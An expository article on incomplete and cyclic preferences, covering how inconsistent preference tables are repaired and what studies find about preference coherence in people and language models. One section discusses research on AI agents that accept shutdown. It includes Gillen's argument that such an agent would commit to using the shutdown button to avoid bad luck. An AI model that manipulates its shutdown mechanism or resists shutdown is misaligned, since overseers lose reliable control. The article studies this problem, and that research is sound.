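| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
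| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any swap of anchovy for pepperoni. Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If both dropped these vetoes, they would sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom.

The contract has to take account of how often each swap is available. Suppose that on one evening in four they have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy. On the other three, they have an anchovy pizza and can swap it for pepperoni. The results are:

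| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

David would reject the contract in the second row, because he would lose too much anchovy. The contract in the last row leaves the share of anchovy unchanged and replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni, so both men gain. A random draw when they sign decides whether David keeps his veto. After the draw, a utility function fits their joint choices among the three toppings. If David keeps his veto, anchovy and pepperoni can have the same utility.

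Wentworth and Lorell argue that a strongly incomplete committee can always gain from some random contract like this, so its preferences are unstable until a single utility function describes them. They present this as an intuitive argument and list several weaknesses. For example, if John and David disagree about which swaps are likely, there might be no probability that suits both. Their model also assumes that the members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. One commenter added that contracts cost money to write, and that people with private information can't always reach a deal that benefits everyone.

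Thornley's main reply was that the contract fixes a fault in the veto rule, under which the agent considers only one trade at a time. An agent that looks ahead would trade mushroom for anchovy whenever it knew it could then get pepperoni, so it would need no contract. Wentworth objected that real agents don't know in advance which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that such agents can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble and still avoid dominated strategies.

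Thornley points out that completing the preferences of agents who can't look ahead doesn't always help. Suppose a designer expects one of two equally likely situations. In one, choosing A means missing a later chance to get A+, and in the other, choosing B means missing a later chance to get B+. An agent who chooses A with probability *p* misses out with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, whatever *p* is. A fixed preference between A and B reduces this probability only if one situation is more likely than the other.

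These replies show that an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't always have a reason to fill them. But Wentworth noticed that in Thornley's examples the agent never has a reason to keep them either. An agent that prefers X to Y will resist having that preference reversed, because it would then choose Y, but an agent with a gap between X and Y loses nothing, by its own standards, if someone gives it a preference for X. Thornley calls this a serious limitation that he doesn't yet know how to overcome.

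### Agents that accept being shut down

Thornley wants to use gaps to build artificial agents that don't resist being shut down. If an agent has complete preferences, even a slight improvement to what it could achieve by running longer can make it prefer to avoid shutdown. Under his proposal, the agent has preferences between outcomes in which people shut it down at the same time, but none between outcomes in which they shut it down at different times. It would then work hard while running, but it wouldn't give up anything to change how long it ran.

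The AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen argues that such an agent would complete its preferences if it had the chance. In his example, the agent learns whether it has been lucky, which has a probability of 90%, and can then shut itself down or continue. It prefers continuing after good luck to continuing after bad luck, but can't compare either with shutdown. Suppose it normally shuts itself down half the time, whatever its luck. It could instead commit to shutting down every time it is unlucky and 44.4% of the time it is lucky:

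| | Continues, lucky | Continues, unlucky | Shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Commitment | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The commitment is better by the agent's own standards, because it replaces a worse outcome with a better one and leaves the chance of shutdown unchanged. But the agent now acts as if shutdown were as good as continuing after good luck, and better than continuing after bad luck. It also uses the shutdown button to avoid bad results, something its designers didn't want. Thornley had already acknowledged this kind of behavior as a limitation of his proposal.

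Other researchers disagree about whether shutdown requires incomplete preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sides with Thornley and Petersen, and suggests building AI tools whose preferences are consistent within a task but don't fit one overall utility function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, as money had over the mug in the earlier example. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions a premise of one of Thornley's theorems, that the agent doesn't mind whether it tries to manipulate the shutdown button. An agent that cared about human preferences probably would mind disobeying an order to shut down.

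Thornley and his coauthors trained simple reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, to choose at random between shorter and longer runs. They did this by reducing the reward when an agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The experiment shows that training can produce this pattern in simple agents, but it doesn't test Gillen's prediction, which is about agents that can make commitments about their later choices.

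## Turning an inconsistent table into a utility function

An agent whose preferences contain a cycle may still need one number per option, for example to produce a full ranking or to predict a comparison that nobody has made. Several methods can compute these numbers from any table, but their results don't always match.

In the altered table for the person with four job offers, D beats A by 1 because of the commute. The other five margins still fit her original utilities of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.

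| Margin of row over column | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.375 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| **C** | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.375 |
| **D** | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |

### Averaging the margins

One method is to choose the utilities whose differences come closest to the recorded margins, by minimizing the sum of the squared errors across all entries. This is ordinary least squares. Jiang and colleagues call their version HodgeRank, after a branch of geometry called Hodge theory.

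For a full table whose entries all count equally, the best utility for each option is its average margin. At the best fit, the errors in each row sum to zero, because otherwise a small change to that option's utility would reduce the total squared error. If the utilities are shifted to sum to zero, the fitted margins in an option's row add up to *n* times its utility. The recorded margins have the same sum, so the utility is their average. In the altered table, this gives the order A, B, D, C.

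The fit splits the table into the two parts described in the first section, one made of differences in utility and a leftover made of cycles:

| | Recorded margin | Difference in utility | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A over D | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B over D | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C over D | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
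| **Sum of squares** | 5.75 | 1.25 | 4.5 |

The leftover is the sum of two loops, A over B over D over A and A over C over D over A, each with a margin of 0.75 at every step. These loops account for 4.5 of the total of 5.75, or 78%. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the leftover to measure how far to trust the ranking, and by that standard the order A, B, D, C deserves little trust.

The leftover for A and D is twice as large as any other, which correctly suggests that this entry is the inconsistent one. But least squares still uses the entry to compute the scores of A and D, so the error also affects how they compare with the other options. When the margin of A over D fell from 2 to −1, A's average fell by 3/4 and D's rose by 3/4. D had been 0.5 behind C, so it moved ahead of C, although the person still prefers C to D.

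The effect would have been smaller in a longer list, because changing one margin by 3 changes each of the two options' utilities by only 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of options. If she had also compared the four offers with three others, and all the new margins had fitted her original utilities, D would have risen by 3/7 and stayed behind C. If she had kept to the original four but recorded a more extreme margin, with D beating A by 4, D would have come first, with a utility of 0.625.

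### Reversing as few comparisons as possible

Another method ignores the sizes of the margins and picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. The altered table has two circular triads, one among A, B and D and the other among A, C and D. They share only the comparison D over A, so reversing it is the only single change that removes both. The resulting ranking is A, B, C, D, which agrees with five of her six preferences. The least-squares order agrees with only four, because it also places D above C.

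The answer stays the same if each reversal is weighted by the margin it overturns. Reversing D over A has a weight of 1. Any repair that keeps D over A has to reverse another comparison in each triad, for a total weight of at least 1.5.

This method gives a ranking but no cardinal utilities. To get them, the person could delete the entry for A and D and fit utilities to the remaining five margins, which recovers 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 with no error. She could also minimize the sum of the absolute errors instead of their squares. This recovers her original utilities too, because a single error of 3 is less than the sum of the smaller errors when they are spread over five entries.

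### Choosing between the repairs

The right repair depends on why the table is inconsistent. If every entry contains a small random error of about the same size, least squares makes good use of all the entries. If one entry contains a large slip, it is better to find and correct only that entry. If D over A is a considered judgement about the commute, both repairs discard a real preference.

Averaging also uses the strength of each preference. Jiang and colleagues point out that if only wins and losses count, preferring a five-star film to a one-star film counts the same as preferring a three-star film to a two-star film. But strong preferences can mislead. In the earlier Elo example, player 2 scored higher than player 1 by beating player 3 easily, even though player 1 narrowly beat both. If one option beats all the others, a ranking with the fewest reversals always puts it first.

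For rankings collected from voters, Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin about how far the two approaches can differ. If one method ranks option A first and option B last, the other method also ranks A above B. Otherwise, the two orders can differ in any way.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Averaging a full table takes only addition and division. If entries are missing, least squares still only requires solving *n* linear equations, which takes roughly *n*³ steps. Finding the fewest reversals is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to finish in a time that grows only as a power of *n*. Checking every ranking is easy for four options, which have 24 rankings, but twenty options have more than two billion billion.

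More than one ranking may require the fewest reversals. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, reversing any one of the three comparisons removes the cycle, while least squares gives a three-way tie. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an essay on repairing preferences, examined every table of wins and losses for up to five options, including tables with blanks and ties. On average, 2.6 rankings tied for the fewest reversals with three options, and 9.4 with five. Only about 10% of the five-option tables had a single best ranking.

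An agent that has to act can break such ties at random or by some further rule, but then part of its new ranking doesn't come from its old preferences. Least squares avoids this arbitrary choice but erases all three preferences in the cycle.

### When some pairs are missing

Row averages are unreliable when an option has been compared with only some of the others, since it may score well just because those options were weak. Least squares handles this by measuring errors only for the pairs that someone has compared. As long as a chain of comparisons connects all the options, the utilities are still unique up to an added constant.

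When some pairs are missing from the table, the leftover can contain two kinds of cycle. Jiang and colleagues call a cycle local if it is built from sets of three options whose comparisons are all filled in. The rest of the leftover is global, meaning that it satisfies the triangle identity for every complete set of three, but its margins around some longer loop do not sum to zero.

In the earlier example of a ring, the person prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, each by 1, and makes no other comparisons. Least squares gives all four offers a utility of 0, so the whole table is left over as global inconsistency. If she then compares A with C and finds them equal, the loop divides into two triads, ABC and ACD, and the margins around each sum to 2. The entire leftover is now local, although none of her earlier answers has changed.

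Jiang and colleagues suggest using this split to decide which parts of a ranking to trust. In their example, a group of gourmets' combined preferences may form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of the gourmets prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. Most of the inconsistency is then local, so the ranking is reliable for options ranked far apart but not for those ranked close together.

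This reading can mislead, because a full table never has a global part, whatever its contradictions. The leftover in the altered job table is entirely local, even though the entry that causes it compares the offers she originally ranked first and last. "Local" means that the cycles can be built from triads, and the options in a triad need not be close in value.

Global cycles may be rare in large collections of ratings. In the data that Netflix released for a prize competition, viewers had left more than 99% of the possible ratings blank, but Jiang and colleagues found that all but 0.22% of pairs of films had at least one viewer in common. When global cycles do occur, separating them from local ones directly can take a number of steps proportional to *n*⁹, compared with *n*³ for calculating the utilities.

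### Saaty's index and its rivals

Before repairing a table, an analyst may want to know whether it is consistent enough to use. In 1977, Thomas Saaty proposed the most popular measure for tables of ratios. It compares the table with one made from weights.

If the table is consistent, every ratio *a*(*i*, *j*) equals *w*(*i*)/*w*(*j*), so multiplying it by *w*(*j*) gives *w*(*i*). Adding up these products along row *i* gives *n* times *w*(*i*). In the language of linear algebra, the weights are an eigenvector of the table, and *n* is the eigenvalue. An inconsistent table also has an eigenvector of positive weights, but its eigenvalue, written λ, is greater than *n*. Saaty's consistency index is

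CI = (λ − *n*)/(*n* − 1).

He then divided this by the average index of many random tables of the same size and suggested accepting a table if the result, called the consistency ratio, is at most 0.1.

*A survey of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (Brunelli, 2018) uses an example to show that inconsistency comes in degrees. An expert judges A to be twice as good as B and B three times as good as C, so A should be six times as good as C. If the expert says four instead, the consistency ratio is below 0.02, low enough for the table to be accepted, whereas an answer of one-fifth puts the ratio above 1.

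For the altered job table, treating the margins as logarithms of ratios gives λ = 5.29 and an index of 0.43. The average index for random tables with four options is about 0.9, so the ratio of the two is 0.48, almost five times the limit. Under Saaty's test, she should reconsider her answers.

Other inconsistency indices can rank two tables in a different order. Brunelli describes sixteen of them. Some use only the worst triad, while most take some kind of average. In the altered job table, the margins around the two circular triads sum to 3, and those around the other two sum to 0. Suppose the margins in someone else's table sum to 2.5 around each of its four triads. The job table is more inconsistent by an index based on the worst triad, because 3 is greater than 2.5, but less inconsistent by an index based on the average of the squares, because 4.5 is less than 6.25.

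Jonathan Barzilai proposed one of the sixteen indices in 1998. It is the share of the squared log-ratios that least squares leaves unexplained, which for the job table is the same 78% as before. When Brunelli added random errors to consistent tables with six options, many of the indices ranked the resulting tables similarly, but several did not.

The threshold of 0.1 is harder to defend than the index. Brunelli and Corrente (2025), in *Do Inconsistency Indices Measure Inconsistency of Preferences?*, point out that researchers have justified the indices only as ways of ranking tables by inconsistency. A ratio of 0.1 therefore doesn't show that a table is one-tenth as inconsistent as a random one, just as an option with an ordinal utility of 2 isn't necessarily twice as good as one with a utility of 1. Brunelli and Corrente propose asking the analyst which increases in inconsistency seem equally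 large, and choosing an index that fits the answers.

A high index is still a useful warning, but it isn't enough to decide what to do next. According to Brunelli, researchers disagree about whether automatic corrections make the final weights more reliable, but agree that it is good to involve the person who made the comparisons. She may recognize an entry as a slip, or explain that it is right and the table leaves out a factor, such as the commute.

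### A neural network trained on bad answers

With thousands of options, nobody can recheck every triad. A common alternative is to train a neural network to score each option, adjusting it until the scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible.

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* summarizes an experiment in which Kirchner (2022) tried this on lists whose correct order he knew. The network learned from pairs of items, using the Bradley–Terry formula to turn differences in score into probabilities. It recovered the correct order even when 10% of the answers were random. Random errors mostly cancel out over many comparisons because they rarely favor the same item repeatedly.

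Kirchner then changed the comparisons so that part of the order formed a loop. The network still found a reasonable overall order, but gave the items near the loop very similar scores. If every pair has been compared equally often, options in a loop that have the same number of wins must get the same score, because the fit, like the Elo fit described earlier, matches total wins.

Kirchner suggests that similar scores may be appropriate for options in a preference loop, because options that are hard to tell apart probably have similar utilities. That makes sense if the loop comes from noise, but not if the agent gives the same cyclic answers every time, because then it has no trouble telling the options apart.

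### What repairs fail to keep

Least squares can change a part of the table that was already consistent. In the altered job table, her preferences are consistent among A, B and C, and also among B, C and D. The repair with the fewest reversals keeps both orders, while least squares keeps the order of A, B and C but swaps C and D.

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* shows that neither method always keeps such groups, and measures how often least squares does on tables of wins and losses, counting a tie as keeping a preference. Least squares kept every consistent group in 96.5% of all tables with four options, but in only 32.6% of about 65,000 random tables with ten.

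No method can do much better without producing a number of rankings that grows exponentially with the number of options. A table can consist of *k* separate three-option cycles, stacked so that everything in a higher cycle beats everything in a lower one. Choosing two options from each cycle gives a consistent group, and each cycle has three possible pairs, so there are 3ᵏ such groups. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in each cycle, so it keeps at most 2ᵏ of the groups. Keeping every group in at least one ranking therefore takes at least (3/2)ᵏ rankings, which is at least 58 for ten cycles (30 options).

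If every option in one group beats every option outside it, the fewest-reversals method always ranks the whole group on top. For least squares on wins and losses, this is a conjecture in the essay, but it held for all tables with up to five options and for all the random tables tested, which had up to 13.

Neither repair works for gambles in general. A table of margins between prizes has one entry for $1 million against $5 million, but the person with Allais preferences would have to value the extra $4 million less in her first choice than in her second. One entry can't record both values, so the table already leaves out the conflict before either repair is applied.

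She could instead list the four gambles as separate options, but if her preferences among them form no cycle, the fewest-reversals method reverses none of those preferences. The essay considers allowing any preferences between gambles. This can represent every contradiction, but even a few prizes can be combined into infinitely many gambles, and the author found no way to repair preferences in that form.

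### Keeping the cycles

An agent can keep every comparison instead of repairing the table, and choose by a rule that works even when the comparisons form cycles. One such rule, from Fishburn's theory, is to choose at random using a lottery that no option beats on average.

In the altered job table, the lottery gives A, B and D a probability of 1/3 each and C a probability of 0. Its average margin over A, B or D is 0, and its average margin over C is (1.5 + 0.5 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5. Both repairs put A first, but the lottery gives A no advantage over D, because D beats A directly and no other entries in the table override that result.

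The lottery can also give surprising results when the cycle is uneven. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the fire example, monitoring beats evacuating by 1, fighting the fire beats monitoring by 0.5, and evacuating beats fighting the fire by 2. The lottery assigns probability 4/7 to monitoring, 2/7 to fighting the fire, and 1/7 to evacuating. Evacuating gets the lowest probability even though it has the highest average margin. Every action breaks even against the lottery, which makes the lottery safe against a rival who picks the best reply, but a manager facing a fire has no such rival.

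Game theorists call this kind of lottery a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, a method for training language models that uses this idea. A model first learns to predict which of two responses people would prefer, taking both responses as input instead of scoring each one separately. The method then trains the language model toward a way of responding that people would prefer at least half the time when compared with any other.

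Comparing every pair among 1,000 responses takes 499,500 predictions, while scoring each response takes only 1,000. General preference models, another approach from research on language models, need only one pass over each response. They give each response a list of numbers and compute the margins from those lists, which still allows cycles. The study by Bertrand and colleagues uses the same idea when it describes each player with two numbers.

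### Why models with cycles are harder to fit

Such a model is harder to fit than the Bradley–Terry model. To fit a model, researchers look for the numbers that make the observed choices most probable, usually by maximizing the logarithm of that probability, called the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model is concave, which means it has no separate lower peaks, so a program that keeps climbing will reach the best fit.

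Makhijani and Ugander proved that a model with this property cannot produce a cycle if each choice probability depends only on numbers attached to the two options. The theorem holds however many numbers each option has, so it covers models with several scores per option and models in which some options are noisier than others.

Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the probability of choosing an option with numbers *x* over one with numbers *y*, and suppose the logarithm of *f* is concave. Suppose also that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, so all three probabilities are above 0.5. Each option appears once in the first position and once in the second, so averaging the three pairs of inputs gives the same list of numbers, *m*, in both positions. By concavity, *f*(*m*, *m*) is at least the geometric mean of the three probabilities, which is above 0.5. But two identical options are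 each chosen half the time, so *f*(*m*, *m*) must be exactly 0.5. This contradiction means that such a cycle is impossible when the logarithm of *f* is concave.

The theorem doesn't apply to a table with a separate probability for every pair. Researchers can easily fit such a table from the observed proportions, and it can contain any cycle. But as Makhijani and Ugander note, it offers no basis for predicting a pair that nobody has compared. Their result therefore means that a model either excludes cycles, can't predict unseen pairs, or risks getting stuck on a fit that isn't the best.

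That risk matters less for neural networks. Their log-likelihood isn't concave in the weights even when they give each option a single score, yet researchers train them successfully. The theorem is a stronger reason to prefer single scores in small statistical studies, where the guarantee of finding the best fit is useful.

### Testing whether one score is enough

An analyst can check whether a single score is good enough by hiding some comparisons, fitting utilities to the rest, and seeing how well they predict the hidden ones. In the altered job table, hiding one entry at a time and using least squares gives:

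| Hidden comparison | Predicted margin | Recorded margin |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.5 | 1 |
| A over C | 0 | 1.5 |
| A over D | 2 | −1 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over D | −0.5 | 1 |
| C over D | −1 | 0.5 |

The utilities predict the right winner only for the pair B and C. They predict a tie between A and C and get the other four pairs wrong. With so few comparisons, one inconsistent entry spoils almost every prediction.

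The same test does better with more options. With the three extra offers from earlier, whose margins all fit her original utilities, it predicts four of these six pairs correctly. It still gets A against D wrong and narrowly misses C against D. A single score can therefore predict well even when one comparison depends on a reason specific to that pair, as long as most of the others follow a common scale.

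When cycles are common and repeat in the same direction, adding more data of the same kind won't remove the errors. A model with several numbers per option may then predict better, as Bertrand and colleagues found for games. But better prediction doesn't show that one agent has cyclic preferences, since pooling answers from several orderings can produce the same pattern. (The next section discusses mixtures of orderings in language models.)

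An analyst who needs a ranking can still use the single score if she also reports the leftover inconsistency. For the job offers, she would report that A comes first under either repair, that the order of C and D depends on the repair, and that the person said they prefer D to A.

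## What measured preferences look like in people and in language models

Fitting one score per option does little harm if preferences are nearly consistent, but it can mislead if they are not. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have tested whether people's preferences are consistent. Researchers now run similar tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Three marriage partners

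In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May published an experiment in which 62 college students compared three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

X is ahead of Y on intelligence and money, Y is ahead of Z on intelligence and looks, and Z is ahead of X on looks and money. A student who prefers whoever is ahead on more criteria therefore chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which is a cycle like the one with jobs K, L and M in an earlier section. Seventeen of the 62 students (27%) gave these answers.

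The students preferred X to Y by 39 to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5, and Z to X by 33 to 29, so the group's majorities also formed a cycle. This can happen even if no member of a group has cyclic preferences (Condorcet's paradox), but here some students must have had them. A student with a transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so 62 such students could have cast at most 124 votes with the majority. The actual number was 39 + 57 + 33 = 129.

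Noise is also an unlikely explanation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, cycles in the two directions are equally likely, but the opposite cycle requires a preference for Z over Y, which only five students had. The study is good evidence that some people count criteria. It doesn't show how often everyday preferences form cycles, because May designed the three partners to divide the criteria this way.

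### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky asked people the same questions many times. His 1969 experiment used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| 2 | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 3 | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| 4 | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| 5 | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Subjects saw each prize as a number, but each chance of winning as the shaded part of a circle. The circles for neighboring gambles look almost the same, so a subject might ignore the difference and take the gamble with the larger prize. The circles for gambles 1 and 5 look clearly different, so the same subject might take the one with the better chance of winning. A subject who chooses this way is following the threshold rule that produced a cycle among jobs P, Q and R.

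Tversky gave eighteen students a preliminary test and kept the eight who tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. Those eight then compared each pair of gambles 20 times, and six of them usually followed this pattern. Tversky concluded that their choices violated weak stochastic transitivity. The six-out-of-eight result doesn't estimate how common the pattern is, because he had selected the subjects for it.

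### Rankings that change between occasions

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalyzed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They argued that violations of weak stochastic transitivity don't prove that anyone has intransitive preferences, because a person might have a transitive ranking every time she answers but change rankings between answers.

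As earlier sections explained, a random mixture of rankings can produce a cycle. Suppose someone uses each of these rankings of Tversky's gambles a fifth of the time:

- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
- 2, 3, 4, 5, 1
- 3, 4, 5, 1, 2
- 4, 5, 1, 2, 3
- 5, 1, 2, 3, 4

She picks gamble 1 over gamble 2 with probability 0.8, and likewise 2 over 3, 3 over 4, and 4 over 5. But she also picks 5 over 1 with probability 0.8. Her choices look like those of Tversky's subjects, although each choice comes from a transitive ranking.

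Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober found that the data from many of the studies fit some mixture of transitive rankings. Summarizing the research on people in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) similarly write that people do make intransitive judgments, mostly about options they value almost equally, but that gross violations are rare once a model allows for noise.

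However, fitting a mixture is a weak requirement, because the mixture may contain strange rankings. The ranking 3, 4, 5, 1, 2, for example, follows neither the gambles' prizes nor their chances of winning. A more natural mixture would contain only two rankings, one by prize and one by chance of winning. But it can't reproduce Tversky's pattern, because the person would then pick gamble 1 over gamble 2 exactly as often as over gamble 5. The threshold rule explains the pattern more simply. The reanalysis therefore weakens the case that people have cyclic preferences without showing that their preferences are transitive.

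### Five hundred outcomes

The best-known study of this kind on language models is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

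The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They chose many of the pairs as they went, favoring pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model that gives each outcome its own average utility and amount of noise.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

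Part of the fall in cycles could come from less noise. In an earlier example, someone with a utility function compared each pair of job offers B, C and D once, and her answers formed a cycle 21% of the time. Doubling all her utilities lowers that figure to 13%, and quadrupling them lowers it to 3%, though her ranking stays the same. A model that answers more decisively will have fewer accidental cycles even if its underlying preferences are no more coherent.

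Some models also tended to answer "A", or to answer "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way for a model to express indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. Their evidence is that utilities fit the answers much better after they average over both orders of the outcomes, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split. But averaging would also improve the fit if a meaningless bias toward one letter determined the answer whenever the outcomes were close in value, so the better fit doesn't settle which explanation is right.

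### Choosing a task and then doing it

Choosing between an asteroid and a kayak has no consequences for a language model, so in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. In one experiment, each model compared 900 pairs of questions, mostly from Quora, and answered the question it preferred in each pair.

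Nearly all the models clearly preferred questions that invited the kind of abstract, reflective writing they produce when free to write about anything. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They also chose the shorter of two tasks more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors.

More capable models again had fewer cycles. On the Quora questions, the correlation between a model's capability index score and its rate of cycles was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect downward trend.

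Part of this trend comes from position bias. Wang and colleagues randomized which option came first, so if a model always picks the first option, its recorded choice for each pair is random. 25% of its triads will then be circular, even if it has a consistent ranking that doesn't affect its choices. Some of the biases were very large. On a set of professional tasks, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first of two equally attractive options were 257 to 1.

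After the researchers excluded the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation on the Quora questions weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which could easily be chance with 14 models. On the professional tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was −0.25.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because they consider a model with cyclic choices incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable if the concern is that someone could exploit the model. But a researcher who wants to know whether the model has a ranking should remove the bias first, for example by asking each question in both orders.

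### Several rankings in one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) take the idea that Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober applied to people and apply it to language models. They tested seven models with public weights on four tasks, each with 50 items (1,225 pairs). In the two tasks with correct answers, the models chose which of two American cities has more people or which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose the funnier of two jokes or which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice.

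The researchers first tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to pick A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. They ranked the items by how often each one won and fitted a curve that turned differences in winning rate into probabilities. They then simulated 1,000 tables from that curve to see how large the violations would be if the choices came from one ranking with ordinary noise. In nearly all cases, the real violations were significantly larger. This was also true within each wording and each order of presentation.

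The size of the violations varied widely. The average violation exceeded the simulated one by only 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, but by about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise explains the choices. Their result doesn't rule out the model used in *Utility Engineering*, which allows some options to be noisier than others. Choices generated by such a model can break the strong condition even though they come from a single utility function, like the choices among jobs X, Y and Z in an earlier section.

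But unequal noise can't explain every violation. One of the models, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If these probabilities are accurate, they violate even the weak condition, which Thurstone's model with independent errors always meets.

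Next, the researchers fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, each with some probability that an answer is random. The table shows the effective number of rankings, which accounts for their weights. Two rankings with equal weights count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as 1.4.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
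| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

One ranking was enough, or nearly enough, in nine of the 28 cases. Gemma 4 31B needed only one on three of the four tasks, including the moral dilemmas, where it consistently protected children and pregnant women. The highest counts are less reliable, because in tests on simulated data the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five.

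The researchers checked whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise by hiding a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden probabilities at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

A model can produce several rankings because it is confused about a fact, even if it doesn't have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its most common ranking. Sets of three cities that included Denver broke the strong condition 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all sets. The model seems to have been confused about one fact. Chawla and colleagues accept that tasks with correct answers reveal this kind of confusion, but interpret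 the moral dilemmas as revealing competing values. They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated between options.

The mixture doesn't explain all the inconsistency either. Gemma 3 12B needed only one ranking for the half-lives, yet its average violation was about 4 percentage points higher than the simulated one. A single Bradley–Terry ranking can't produce that excess, even with some random answers added, because it always meets the strong condition.

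### How accuracy can be high when a single ranking fails

These results and those of Mazeika and colleagues can both be true, because one utility function can predict most of a model's choices even when a statistical test firmly rejects it. Predictive accuracy and the test give different weight to difficult pairs.

Suppose a model compares 50 options and always picks the higher-ranked one if the two are at least four places apart. For closer pairs, its answer is fixed but arbitrary, as if decided by a single coin toss for each pair. Of the 1,225 pairs, 144 are this close. A utility function with the right ranking correctly predicts the other 1,081 and about half of the close ones, for an accuracy of about 94%.

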